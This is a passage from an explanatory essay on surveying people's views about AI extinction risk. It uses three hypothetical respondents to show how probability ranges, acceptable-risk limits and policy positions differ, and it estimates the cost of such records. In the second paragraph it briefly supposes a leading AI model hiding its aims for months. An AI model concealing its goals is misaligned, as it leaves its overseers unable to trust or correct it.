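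Victor and Joan have identical probabilities but disagree about a joint pause, because Joan would accept much less risk. Hana and Victor agree about both a joint pause and a pause by the United States alone, although Victor thinks extinction is ten times as likely as Hana does. If a pollster asked only whether the United States should pause, all three would say no. Joan would say no because she expects Chinese companies to carry on, but she would readily support a treaty.

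We can also use the ranges to judge whose policy is likely to change. Hana's whole range is below the risk she would accept, and Joan's whole range is above the risk Joan would accept. Victor's limit of 15% falls inside his range, so evidence that would not greatly surprise him could change his position. If a leading model turned out to have hidden its aims for months, and all three gave this evidence a likelihood ratio of 3, Hana's estimate would rise from 1% to about 3%, and Victor's and Joan's from 10% to 25%. Only Victor's estimate would cross his limit, so a campaigner seeking support for a joint pause after such an incident would do best to approach him.

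Asking Joan whether she supports a pause is certainly better than inferring it from her probabilities, so the record lists some of the policies she supports. The other entries help predict her response to events and proposals that nobody has asked her about yet. Because answers about acceptable risk depend so much on wording, the record should include the exact question.

### Time and effort

Each record in the table needs ten answers, counting both ends of the range, and several take some thought. The IST survey had 70 questions, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*.

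If a record takes ten minutes and a label takes ten seconds, a pollster could collect 60 labels in the time needed for one record. With 60 times as many respondents, the margin of error would be almost eight times smaller. At ESPAI's rate of pay, $50 for 15 minutes, 1,000 records would cost about $33,000. Records are a poor use of money for a national poll on whether people want AI regulated. A single direct question about regulation would be better than either a record or a label.

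Recording the views of 50 influential decision-makers, such as heads of AI companies, ministers and members of expert panels, would take only a little over eight hours of their time in total. The bigger problem is that some would refuse. A chief executive who said on the record that a 15% risk of extinction was acceptable would probably see the figure in headlines the next day. Anonymity would help in surveys of groups, but not when the public wants to know what a particular leader thinks.

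The form should also let people leave entries blank if they have no figure. A shorter version could ask only for the probability of extinction with its range, the highest acceptable risk, and a view on one conditional policy. This would reduce the answers from ten to five and still distinguish Hana, Victor and Joan.
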